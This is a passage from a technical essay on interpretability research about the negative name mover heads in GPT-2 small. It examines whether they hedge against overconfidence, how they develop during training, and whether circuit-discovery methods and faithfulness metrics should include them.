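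Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, which accompanies a recorded discussion with Wang, Variengien and their co-author Arthur Conmy, lists questions for follow-up work. Variengien's questions include what the negative heads do outside the name task and whether they ever help to predict the next token. The list does not mention hedging, but the hedging explanation requires that they sometimes do help.

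### When hedging pays

Suppose a model has to choose between two names and puts one of them ahead by d logits. The softmax gives the favoured name a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−d). The prediction loss, also called cross-entropy loss, then has two possible values:

loss if the favoured name is right = ln(1 + e^−d)

loss if the favoured name is wrong = ln(1 + e^d)

The second loss is larger than the first by exactly d. When d is large, raising it by another logit barely lowers the loss if the model is right, because that loss is already close to zero, but adds about one unit of loss if the model is wrong.

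Now suppose a head cuts the lead from 5 to 3.5. If the favoured name is right, the loss rises from 0.007 to 0.030, which costs 0.023. If the favoured name is wrong, the loss falls from 5.007 to 3.530, which saves 1.477. With q for the share of cases in which the favoured name is wrong, the cut breaks even when

(1 − q) × 0.023 = q × 1.477

which gives q ≈ 0.015. Hedging by this amount therefore pays if the favoured name is wrong more than about 1.5% of the time.

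The average loss is ln(1 + e^−d) + qd. It is lowest when d = ln((1 − q) / q), where the model's odds match the true odds.

| Favoured name is wrong | Average loss at d = 5 | Average loss at d = 3.5 | Best d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the time | 0.032 | 0.047 | 5.29 |
| 1% | 0.057 | 0.065 | 4.60 |
| 2% | 0.107 | 0.100 | 3.89 |
| 5% | 0.257 | 0.205 | 2.94 |

Hedging helps only if the model is overconfident. If its error rate is 1%, a small cut from d = 5 would help, but a cut to 3.5 would be too large. If its error rate is 0.5%, the model is already underconfident at d = 5, so any cut does harm.

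The same rule applies to a full vocabulary. A head that slightly lowers the logit for "Mary" across a set of contexts reduces the average loss if the model was, on average, giving "Mary" a higher probability than the fraction of those contexts in which "Mary" comes next.

### The name task cannot reward hedging

Every template in the name task ends with the indirect object, so lowering its score relative to the subject's always makes the choice between the two names worse. This is true even in the 0.7% of sentences where the model scores the subject higher, because the indirect object is still the right answer.

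The hedging explanation is stronger if the negative heads lower whichever name is ahead, because they would then help when the model wrongly favours S. Even then, they would probably hurt more than they help. With both heads removed from the circuit, the mean logit difference is 4.07 instead of 2.62. According to the formulas above, a reduction of that size breaks even at an error rate of about 3.7%, roughly five times the model's actual rate. This comparison is rough because it treats every sentence as if it had the average logit difference and combines results from the circuit with an error rate from the full model.

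The error rate was much higher, 23.4%, when Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time. Heads that lowered the leading name could well reduce the loss in these cases, but they left the circuit's behaviour on such sentences for future work.

The templates also leave out uncertainty about whether a name comes next. In real writing, "gave a drink to" might continue with "the", "them" or "his", but the templates always continue with the name. GPT-2 small gives IO a mean probability of only 49%, and the templates cannot show whether that is too high or too low for real sentences of this form. Evidence that the heads hedge therefore has to come from ordinary text.

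### Why not make the name movers weaker?

One objection is that hedging does not require a separate head. If the name movers make the model overconfident, training could shrink the vectors they write, and other heads would not need to cancel part of their output.

The best reply is that a later head can respond to the combined prediction. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer and run in parallel, so neither can adjust to what the other writes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best lead for a name is 3 logits and that each of two copying heads adds 3 when it acts. The lead is right when one head acts, but it is 6 when both do. Halving each head's output corrects the second case but leaves a lead of only 1.5 in the first. A head in the next layer can read the sum and reduce the lead only when it is too large.

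A later head can also correct copying from many sources, such as induction heads, without a separate change to each source. Head 10.7 is suited to this because its weights direct its attention to almost any word in the text that the model predicts will come next. The head could therefore hedge in a way that weaker name movers could not, but this does not show that training produced it for that purpose.

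Other results are evidence against the simplest version of the hedging explanation, in which the push depends only on how confident the model is. The model's predictions for the words in the text explain only part of where head 10.7 attends, so the head also uses other information.

Head 10.7 also has nothing to attend to if the model is too confident about a word that has not appeared in any form. So the head hedges at most those predictions that the model could have copied from the text.

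### Entropy

In an appendix to *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues measured how head 10.7 affects the model's confidence. Their first measure was entropy:

H = −Σ_t P(t) ln P(t)

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. With two possible tokens, a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.33 and a 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.61.

The researchers computed the entropy of the model's final predictions before and after subtracting one head's output. Most heads lower the entropy, as expected in a model that has to narrow down the next token. Head 10.7 raises it more than any other head, and heads 11.10 and 8.10 also raise it noticeably. Head 8.10 is an S-inhibition head, so a head can make predictions less certain in general and still help on the name task.

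Hedging would raise the entropy of the model's predictions. But entropy doesn't depend on which token actually comes next, so it can't distinguish useful caution from the loss of good information. A head that makes strongly predicted words less likely will usually raise entropy whether or not the model was overconfident.

### Calibration

If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the predictions it gives a 70% probability come true. A calibration curve plots the share of predictions that come true, c(p), against the predicted probability p. For a perfectly calibrated model, c(p) = p.

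McDougall and colleagues reduced this curve to one number by comparing it with the curve of a model that only ever makes predictions with complete certainty. With c*(p) for that model's curve, one way to write the measure is

overconfidence = ⟨c − p, c* − p⟩ / ⟨c* − p, c* − p⟩

where ⟨f, g⟩ is the product of two curves added up over all values of p. The measure is 1 for the completely overconfident model, 0 for a perfectly calibrated one, and negative for a model that is underconfident overall. A score of zero does not guarantee good calibration, because overconfidence at some probabilities can cancel underconfidence at others.

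A head's effect on this measure is the change caused by removing its direct effect, with the sign reversed. According to the plot's caption, head 10.7 decreases overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. The other two heads that raise entropy, 11.10 and 8.10, also stand out.

The text of the appendix adds that removing 10.7's direct effect is enough to turn the model from net overconfident to net underconfident. This contradicts the caption, because if the head decreases overconfidence, removing it should make the model more overconfident. Taken literally, the sentence would be evidence against hedging, since it would mean that the head raises the model's confidence. But the entropy result supports the caption, since removing 10.7 concentrates the probability on fewer tokens. The sentence probably has the direction reversed, and the safer conclusion is that 10.7 reduces the model's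 overconfidence by a relatively large amount.

McDougall and colleagues point out that this effect could be a side effect rather than the reason the head exists. The measure also covers all of the model's predictions, whereas the head acts on words that already appear in the text. A more direct test would take cases in which the model gives a repeated word a probability of 30% just before head 10.7, and count how often that word comes next. If it came next only 20% of the time, lowering its logit would improve the model's predictions.

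The same cases could distinguish hedging from error correction. A head that only hedges would push equally hard against right and wrong predictions made with equal confidence, while a head that corrects errors would push harder against the wrong ones.

### Small costs and large savings

Head 10.7 lowers the mean loss on web text by about 0.01, which answers Variengien's question about whether a negative name mover ever helps. But it makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better, which at first seems to count against the idea that the head protects the model.

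Hedging can reduce the average loss even if it makes most predictions worse. In the example with a 2% error rate, cutting the logit difference from 5 to 3.5 raises the loss by 0.023 in 98% of cases and lowers it by 1.477 in the other 2%, so the average loss falls by 0.007. On web text, the direct effects of two other heads in GPT-2 small, 8.10 and 9.5, also make most predictions worse but reduce the average loss.

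Head 10.7's benefit is concentrated in a small share of predictions. This also fits hedging, but it fits a head that corrects occasional bad copies equally well.

The count of harmed predictions also depends on what the head's output is compared with. McDougall and colleagues replaced the output with its average, which includes some suppression. The head can therefore count as harmful where it suppressed a wrong word less than its average output would have. The count suggests that the head is not useful, but the head's effect on the mean loss is stronger evidence that it is.

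### Three theories of why negative heads form

McDougall and colleagues set out to explain what head 10.7 does. They also propose three theories, which they call speculative, about why such heads form, and they suggest a test for each.

The theory closest to the 2022 conjecture is that negative heads reduce overconfidence. Once a token's probability is close to 1, raising its logit further barely reduces the loss if the token is right but keeps adding to the loss if it is wrong. The entropy and calibration results give this theory some support, although McDougall and colleagues note that these results also fit the other two theories. They suggest examining the passages where the head reduces the loss most, preferably at the stage of training when it is just forming. If the theory is right, the model should have been giving a wrong token in those passages such a high probability that raising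 it further would have gained almost nothing even if the token had been right.

According to the naive copying theory, early heads copy too much and negative heads develop to counteract this. Most English words are more likely to appear in a passage where they have already appeared, so copying is a good first approximation. But it also produces errors like "All's fair in love and love", which the researchers give as evidence. The test is to check whether negative heads form at the same time as copying by other heads, using checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training.

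The third theory starts from tied embeddings, which make the vector that enters the residual stream for "love" also the direction that raises the logit for "love". If nothing changed this vector, the model would tend to predict that each word is followed by itself. Negative heads might have formed to cancel this tendency.

McDougall and colleagues found the strongest negative heads in GPT-2 small and in GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, all of which have tied embeddings. But they also found negative heads in Pythia models, which don't have tied embeddings, so tied embeddings cannot be the whole explanation. One could test the theory by checking whether tokens usually attend to themselves in the negative heads of a model with tied embeddings early in its training.

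The Pythia results also show that copy suppression can develop without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the reason for the backup name movers.

Head 10.7's main exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". All three theories predict that the head would suppress these words less, so the exceptions do not help to choose between the theories. The words' unembedding vectors are shorter than average in GPT-2 small, which may make predictions of them less confident and also weakens the tendency to repeat them through tied embeddings. Seeing "of" once is also little help in predicting whether it will appear again, so heads that copied it would do little to improve the model's predictions.

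The first two theories also overlap. A model that copies words too readily gives them too much probability, so it is overconfident about them. The theories differ in how confident the model has to be before suppression becomes useful. Suppressing a wrong copy can help even if the copied word has a probability of only 10%, whereas the overconfidence theory concerns predictions close to certainty.

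### Why a head formed and what it does now

A head may form for one reason and later reduce the loss mainly in another way. McDougall and colleagues suggest that head 10.7 may have first learned to suppress exact copies and only much later learned to suppress related words, such as "prison" when it attends to "prisons". It could also have formed to cancel the effect of tied embeddings and become useful for calibration later.

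Entropy, calibration and loss measured on the finished model describe the heads' effects at the end of training, but they cannot show why the heads formed. Training checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared and what else was happening in the model at the time, but not what the heads contribute once training is over. The hedging conjecture does not specify whether it is about why the heads formed or what they do now. "Might help" most naturally refers to what they do now, and on that reading the results on web text are more relevant than the order in which heads develop.

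### Copying and suppression during training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced several kinds of head through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they scored the heads in the name circuit for copying and for copy suppression. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Copy suppression heads appeared on the same timescale, but at varying speeds and strengths.

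This fits the naive copying theory's prediction, but only loosely. A window of several billion tokens could contain several stages of development. Tigges and colleagues also counted any head that scored above 10% on the measure that gave 76.9% for head 10.7. Many ordinary late heads in GPT-2 small score far above 10%, so the threshold alone may include heads whose main role is something else.

These heads also had the opposite effect to head 10.7 on the task. Tigges and colleagues found that the model already strongly predicts both names when these heads act, and that the heads weaken the prediction of the name that occurs more often. That name is the subject, which is the wrong answer, so suppressing it helps.

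Dahiya and Blondin (October 2026) describe the order in more detail. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong one. The model with 160 million parameters did worst at step 2,000, when it scored the correct name above the repeated one in only 31.7% of prompts. This was after about 4.2 billion tokens (about 2.1 million per step), within the window that Tigges and colleagues found. Meanwhile, the model got better at predicting text in general, and its loss on a fixed sample fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

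Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the wrong preference to heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80 in this model, and by 0.29 and 0.38 in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. When the researchers changed the name the heads read at S1, the heads' contribution shifted toward the new name, which is good evidence that they were copying.

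The head that later suppresses the repeated name was still nearly inactive at this point, but a thousand steps later it gave S2 85% of its attention. To test whether the missing suppression mattered, the researchers put the head's weights from the end of training into the model at its low point. This raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same change moved the logit difference 68% and 41% of the way.

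*Detection Without Suppression* (2026) reports the dip in 15 training runs from two model families. During the dip, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal state at S2, with 99% accuracy, whether a name had been repeated. A classifier trained on the internal state of an untrained model reached about 89%, so most of that accuracy does not depend on anything the model had learned. Still, the information about repetition was available before the model used it properly.

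These results support the naive copying theory in that copying came first and suppression followed. They are also some evidence against the overconfidence theory, because the 160-million-parameter model was far from certain about the wrong name just before the suppressing head became active. At the low point, it gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%, compared with 1.2% for the correct name. However, the model was not trained on the name-task prompts, and it may have been making much more confident copying mistakes in other passages.

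The suppressing heads that Dahiya and Blondin studied lower the wrong name, while head 10.7 lowers the correct one. Their results therefore concern the order in which copying and suppression develop, and do not directly show how or why 10.7 formed. Dahiya and Blondin also say they cannot explain why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once there is a copy to suppress, or the training data may determine the order. Settling the question would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

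### A small model where suppression raises confidence

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* describes a case where suppression has the opposite effect on confidence. In some of its small models, one of two copying heads covers a shrinking range of numbers during training and finally switches to suppressing copies over the whole range. Suppression is therefore the last main stage to develop here too.

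Replacing the suppressing head with its average output did not change the model's accuracy, but it raised both the loss and the entropy. The head had been making the predictions slightly more confident, whereas head 10.7 makes them less so. The study suggests that suppression adjusts confidence to suit the model's accuracy, raising it in a model that is usually right, like this one, and lowering it in a model that is often wrong, like GPT-2 small.

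This agrees with the loss arithmetic, in which the best lead depends on the error rate. The example also shows that a head can write against the tokens it attends to without hedging. It is weaker evidence about head 10.7, because the two heads in the sorting model run in parallel.

The study also offers a different account of how a suppressing head can arise. Training included weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero. On lists with little variation in the gaps between numbers, the second head contributed too little to keep its weights large. The study suggests that the head became too weak to control even a small range of numbers and instead made slight corrections everywhere. On even simpler lists, training almost switched the head off.

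### Checkpoints of heads that lower the correct name

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest training-time evidence for head 10.7. It studies heads in Pythia models that lower the correct name's score. These models also contain heads that lower the wrong name's score. The paper tests four models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at about ten checkpoints each, using the same 2,000 prompts.

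They applied the logit lens after every layer and averaged the logit difference over the prompts. In some models this average rises above its final value and then falls, which they call an overshoot. If s̄_ℓ is the average after layer ℓ and s̄_L is the average after the last layer, the size of the overshoot is

max_ℓ s̄_ℓ − s̄_L

At each checkpoint they also identified the heads that suppress the correct name and added up how much these heads directly lower the logit difference.

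Suppression broadly followed the overshoot during training. In some periods the two grew together, in others they levelled off or declined after an earlier rise, and in some cases both stayed weak. This fits the idea that suppression develops to correct an excessive preference for the answer. Gupta and colleagues stress that they observed the checkpoints without intervening in training, so the pattern does not establish the cause.

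Overshoot and suppression are also related by construction. Overshoot is how far the logit difference falls after its peak, and a suppressing head that acts after the peak contributes to that fall. If suppression grew for any reason and nothing else changed, the measured overshoot would grow too. A better test of the correction hypothesis would be to check whether the peak rises before suppression does.

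In the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, the two selected suppressing heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1, or 25% of its normal value. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, they lower it by 0.2, or 5%. The logit difference overshoots its final value in the four smaller models but peaks at the output in the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models form the answer more precisely and need less correction. But they selected two suppressing heads in every model, so they may have missed some of the suppression in larger models if it is spread over more heads.

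GPT-2 small shows a similar overshoot in the TransformerLens example, where the logit difference peaks after attention layer 9 and then declines. This peak does not show that heads 10.7 and 11.10 correct overconfidence, because the logit difference compares only the two names. The correct name can be far ahead of the other name while words such as "the" still have much of the probability.

When Gupta and colleagues compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name, the average score peaked at the final layer in all six Pythia models, and the overshoot disappeared. Their result therefore links suppression to an excessive lead over one competing name, whereas the hedging explanation requires the model to give the answer too much probability.

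## Deciding whether the circuit should include them

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 make GPT-2 small worse at the name task, though they may help it on other text. Anyone explaining how the model does this task therefore has to decide whether to include them. Wang and colleagues included both in their 26-head circuit, even though a simpler circuit without them came closer to the full model's score.

### Faithfulness and completeness

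To test a circuit, Wang and colleagues knock out every head outside it and measure how well the rest does the task. F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit C over p_IOI, and F(M) is the same average for the full model M. A circuit is faithful if this gap is small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

For the 26-head circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out parts the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits that run in parallel, and either one is enough to produce the answer. The first circuit alone will match the model's score exactly, but removing it won't lower the score, because the second one still works.

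Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this incompleteness score should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A third criterion, minimality, guards against unnecessary heads. For each head, there must be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing the head along with K changes the circuit's score compared with removing K alone. A change in either direction counts, so harmful heads can pass, and 10.7 and 11.10 pass easily. For induction heads 5.8 and 5.9, the chosen K consists of the two negative heads, probably because these would otherwise push less against the correct name when an induction head is removed, hiding part of the loss.

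### The simpler circuit

The simpler circuit has 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and six earlier heads that help detect the repeated name. Its gap to the full model is 0.1, less than a quarter of the full circuit's gap, although Wang and colleagues call the two comparable.

The simpler circuit can score so well because faithfulness compares only the total logit differences of the circuit and the full model. If the heads' contributions added up, the gap between the two would equal the net contribution of everything left out. For example, if some missing heads raised the logit difference by 1.5 and the others lowered it by 1.4 (invented numbers), the gap would be only 0.1, even though the omitted effects have a combined size of 2.9. A circuit missing only one head that raises the logit difference by 0.46 would score worse.

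This comparison does not isolate the effect of the negative heads, because the simpler circuit also lacks the eight backup name movers and three of the early heads. A cleaner test is to remove only 10.7 and 11.10 from the full circuit, which raises its score to 4.07, or 0.51 above the model's. The paper gives two different scores for the intact circuit, so faithfulness doesn't clearly settle whether to include the two heads. If the correct score is 3.10, removing them widens the gap to the model slightly, from 0.46 to 0.51, but if it is 2.62, removing them narrows the gap from 0.94 to 0.51.

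The gaps also depend on the knockout method. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, an online post, reports that the IOI circuit is much less faithful under a more precise method. It argues that the type of ablation determines which circuit is best, so a difference of a few tenths between two circuits is weak evidence that either is better.

### Knocking out whole classes of heads

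Completeness separates the two circuits better. Removing the name movers leaves the simpler circuit with no heads that copy Mary's name to END. In the full model, the backup name movers and the negative heads make up for most of the loss. When Wang and colleagues removed whole classes of heads or random sets of heads from both, the model scored much higher than the simpler circuit.

They report that the full circuit had small incompleteness scores on both tests. The removal results in their appendix are less favourable, with the full circuit scoring 2.11 without its name movers, about 1.3 below the model without the same heads. However, most of this gap existed before the heads were removed, when the circuit scored 2.62, already 0.94 below the model.

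The test can fail to detect that a circuit lacks negative heads. K can contain only heads that are in the circuit, so testing a circuit without 10.7 and 11.10 never involves removing those two heads. The test reveals their absence only because they respond when other heads are removed. A negative head that always pushed equally hard would not respond this way, so the test could miss its absence if the circuit also lacked helpful heads of the same total strength.

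Omitting either the backup heads or the negative heads makes the simpler circuit's performance drop too much when the name movers are removed. The comparison therefore shows that the simpler circuit is incomplete, but not how much of the problem comes from leaving out the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10.

### The sets that break both circuits

Wang and colleagues also searched for sets K on which a circuit does badly. Their greedy search starts with an empty set. At each step, it draws a random sample of the remaining heads, ten for the full circuit and five for the simpler one, and adds the one with the largest effect. According to the text, the search maximises the incompleteness score, but the printed algorithm picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score.

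Both circuits failed this test by similar amounts. For the full circuit, the incompleteness score reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The paper lists four of the sets that the search found for it:

- 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6, 9.9
- 4.11, 5.8, 8.6, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10
- 2.2, 4.11, 5.5, 10.7
- 2.2, 3.0, 5.8, 9.9, 10.7, 11.2, 11.10

Head 10.7 is in three of the four sets and 11.10 is in two. These counts are weak evidence that the circuit describes the negative heads badly, because 2.2, 5.8 and 9.9 are also in three sets and the first set contains no negative head. All four sets contain at least one previous token head (2.2 or 4.11) and at least one induction head (5.5 or 5.8). These two types of head work together to detect the repeated name. The full model may have other heads that can also detect the repetition but are missing from the circuit. Wang and colleagues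 found the sets hard to interpret and did not test this explanation.

The failures are a reason to doubt that the 26 heads are the whole mechanism, but they don't justify dropping the negative heads, since the simpler circuit does no better.

### What ACDC found

Automated methods have to make the same decision by a fixed rule. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced a search algorithm called ACDC and tried it on the IOI task. ACDC works on edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. It starts at the model's output and works backward, replacing each edge's value with the value from a p_ABC sentence and measuring the effect. If the effect is below a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

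The choice of measure largely determines what happens to the negative heads:

| Measure | ACDC deletes an edge if | Result on the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Signed logit difference | the logit difference falls by less than τ | negative heads missing at every threshold |
| Size of the change | the logit difference moves by less than τ in either direction | poorer match to the known circuit than with the signed measure |
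| KL divergence | the divergence from the full model rises by less than τ | negative heads found only at a very low threshold |

The first result follows from ACDC's rule, which deletes an edge if cutting it lowers the logit difference by less than τ. Cutting the connection from head 10.7 to the output normally raises the logit difference, so ACDC deletes that edge for any positive τ, however strong the head is.

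This rule can also produce a circuit that does the task far better than the model, and such a circuit is a poor explanation of how the model behaves. Conmy and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 4.11 on their sentences, but that some small circuits could exceed 15.

Keeping edges with large effects in either direction should solve the problem in principle, so the poor result of doing so is surprising. Another method in the same study, HISP, ranks components by the absolute size of their estimated effects and did well, so the fault may lie in how ACDC applies the rule one edge at a time. Using the logit difference, HISP scored 0.836 for agreement with the known circuit, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.589 with the signed logit difference and 0.869 with KL divergence.

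With KL divergence and a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all from the known circuit, but neither negative head. With a lower threshold of 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 edges. That circuit included both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, but also many heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

KL divergence does not rule out cancellation either. If the search has already deleted some helpful edges, deleting a negative one can bring the predictions back toward those of the full model.

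Conmy and colleagues identify the negative name movers as a class of component that ACDC tends to miss. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, says that ACDC rediscovered the complete IOI circuit, but the original results contradict this. *APP* (2025) more accurately warns that automated searches may omit components with negative contributions.

Other methods find the two heads more easily. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found both in the first step of its analysis, along with the three name movers and some of the backup name movers. However, part of this run was done by hand, following Wang and colleagues, so the discovery was not fully automatic.

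### Separate scores for separate aims

More recent work often ranks edges by the absolute size of their effects. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) does this to make the circuit complete, even if some of its parts harm performance.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark makes the choice of aim part of the scoring. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, point out that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the parts that help with a task, and the other is to find every part with a strong effect on it. They define faithfulness as a ratio:

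f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the correct answers to the original and the altered sentence, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the full model has f = 1. For circuits that keep a share k of the model's edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. A high CPR is good, and so is a CMD close to 0. If leaving out negative heads pushes f up to 1.3, the extra 0.3 improves CPR but counts against CMD.

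The results show how different the two aims are. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the best CPR for GPT-2 small on the IOI task is 2.43, which means that the circuits with that score favoured the correct answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did, averaged over circuit sizes.

CMD is a better measure if the goal is a complete account, but it still compares totals. It does not test the effect of removing the same heads from the circuit and the model, so omissions with opposite effects can cancel out here too. The leading methods also barely differ in CMD on this task, since most score 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

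Ranking by absolute size can also fill a small circuit with negative edges and leave out the helpful edges they normally oppose. *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by reserving a fixed share of the places for the strongest positive edges and filling the rest by absolute size. For GPT-2 small on the IOI task, this lowered CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 on the validation data. A version that also optimised the selection as a whole barely changed CMD on the test data, from 0.031 to 0.029.

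They also found that 9.1% of the edges in this task changed sign between resamples of the data. Removing the unstable edges improved CPR but more than doubled CMD, so an edge with an inconsistent sign can still matter for reproducing the model's behaviour.

Isolating Path Effects (IPE), the method of Brunello and colleagues, scores whole paths instead of single edges. This could help with negative heads, because it scores a name mover's direct path to the output separately from its path through 10.7. IPE did well on GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24, but its CMD on the same task in Qwen-2.5 was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits. These scores are for whole circuits, so they don't measure how well IPE captures 10.7 and 11.10.

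The benchmark's two scores remain in use, for example in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Another option is to report opposing parts as separate groups. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts components by the sign of their effect, into those that support the correct answer and those that support the hallucination, where the model claims to see an object that is not in the image. It measures how components interact within each group, because a single figure for the whole circuit would mix effects of opposite sign. For the IOI task, this would mean reporting the name movers' push and the negative heads' push as two numbers.

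### Altered prompts

A circuit is more useful if its heads behave the same way on sentences researchers did not use to find it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts that mention the indirect object more than once. The DoubleIO prompts add a clause such as "Mary was happy", and the TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time.

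| Prompts | Logit difference of the original circuit | Logit difference of the full model | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.12 | 3.48 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.72 | 2.12 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 3.17 | 1.23 | 259% |

Including the negative heads does not always prevent a circuit from outperforming the model. The original circuit contains both, yet it scores far above the model on the altered prompts. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the knockouts. The circuit's repetition detectors receive input only from S2, so the knockouts remove the information that Mary's name is also repeated. The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from John more reliably than they do in the full model.

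When Nainani and colleagues looked for new circuits on these prompts, they kept all 26 heads and added 10 connections from the extra mentions of Mary for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. The new circuits reached 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, respectively.

This is only indirect evidence that 10.7 and 11.10 keep their role. The study compares the attention of the name movers and the earlier heads on the different prompts, but does not report separate results for the negative heads. Its search for direct effects on the output covered every head and gave much the same results as on the original prompts, so it would probably have revealed a large change in either negative head. Path patching 10.7 and 11.10 separately on the new prompts would show whether they keep their role.

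### Reproducing the score or predicting an intervention

Someone who only wants to reproduce the model's average score on the original sentences can leave the negative heads out. The simpler circuit has half as many heads and comes closer to that score. A list of the heads that help the model choose "Mary" can also reasonably omit them, as long as it is not meant to explain the size of the logit difference.

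A circuit needs the negative heads if it is meant to predict what happens after a change to the model, because their output depends on other heads. For example, removing name mover 9.9 makes 10.7 push less against "Mary", which offsets part of the loss. A circuit without 10.7 cannot reproduce that effect, even if it closely matches the intact model's score.
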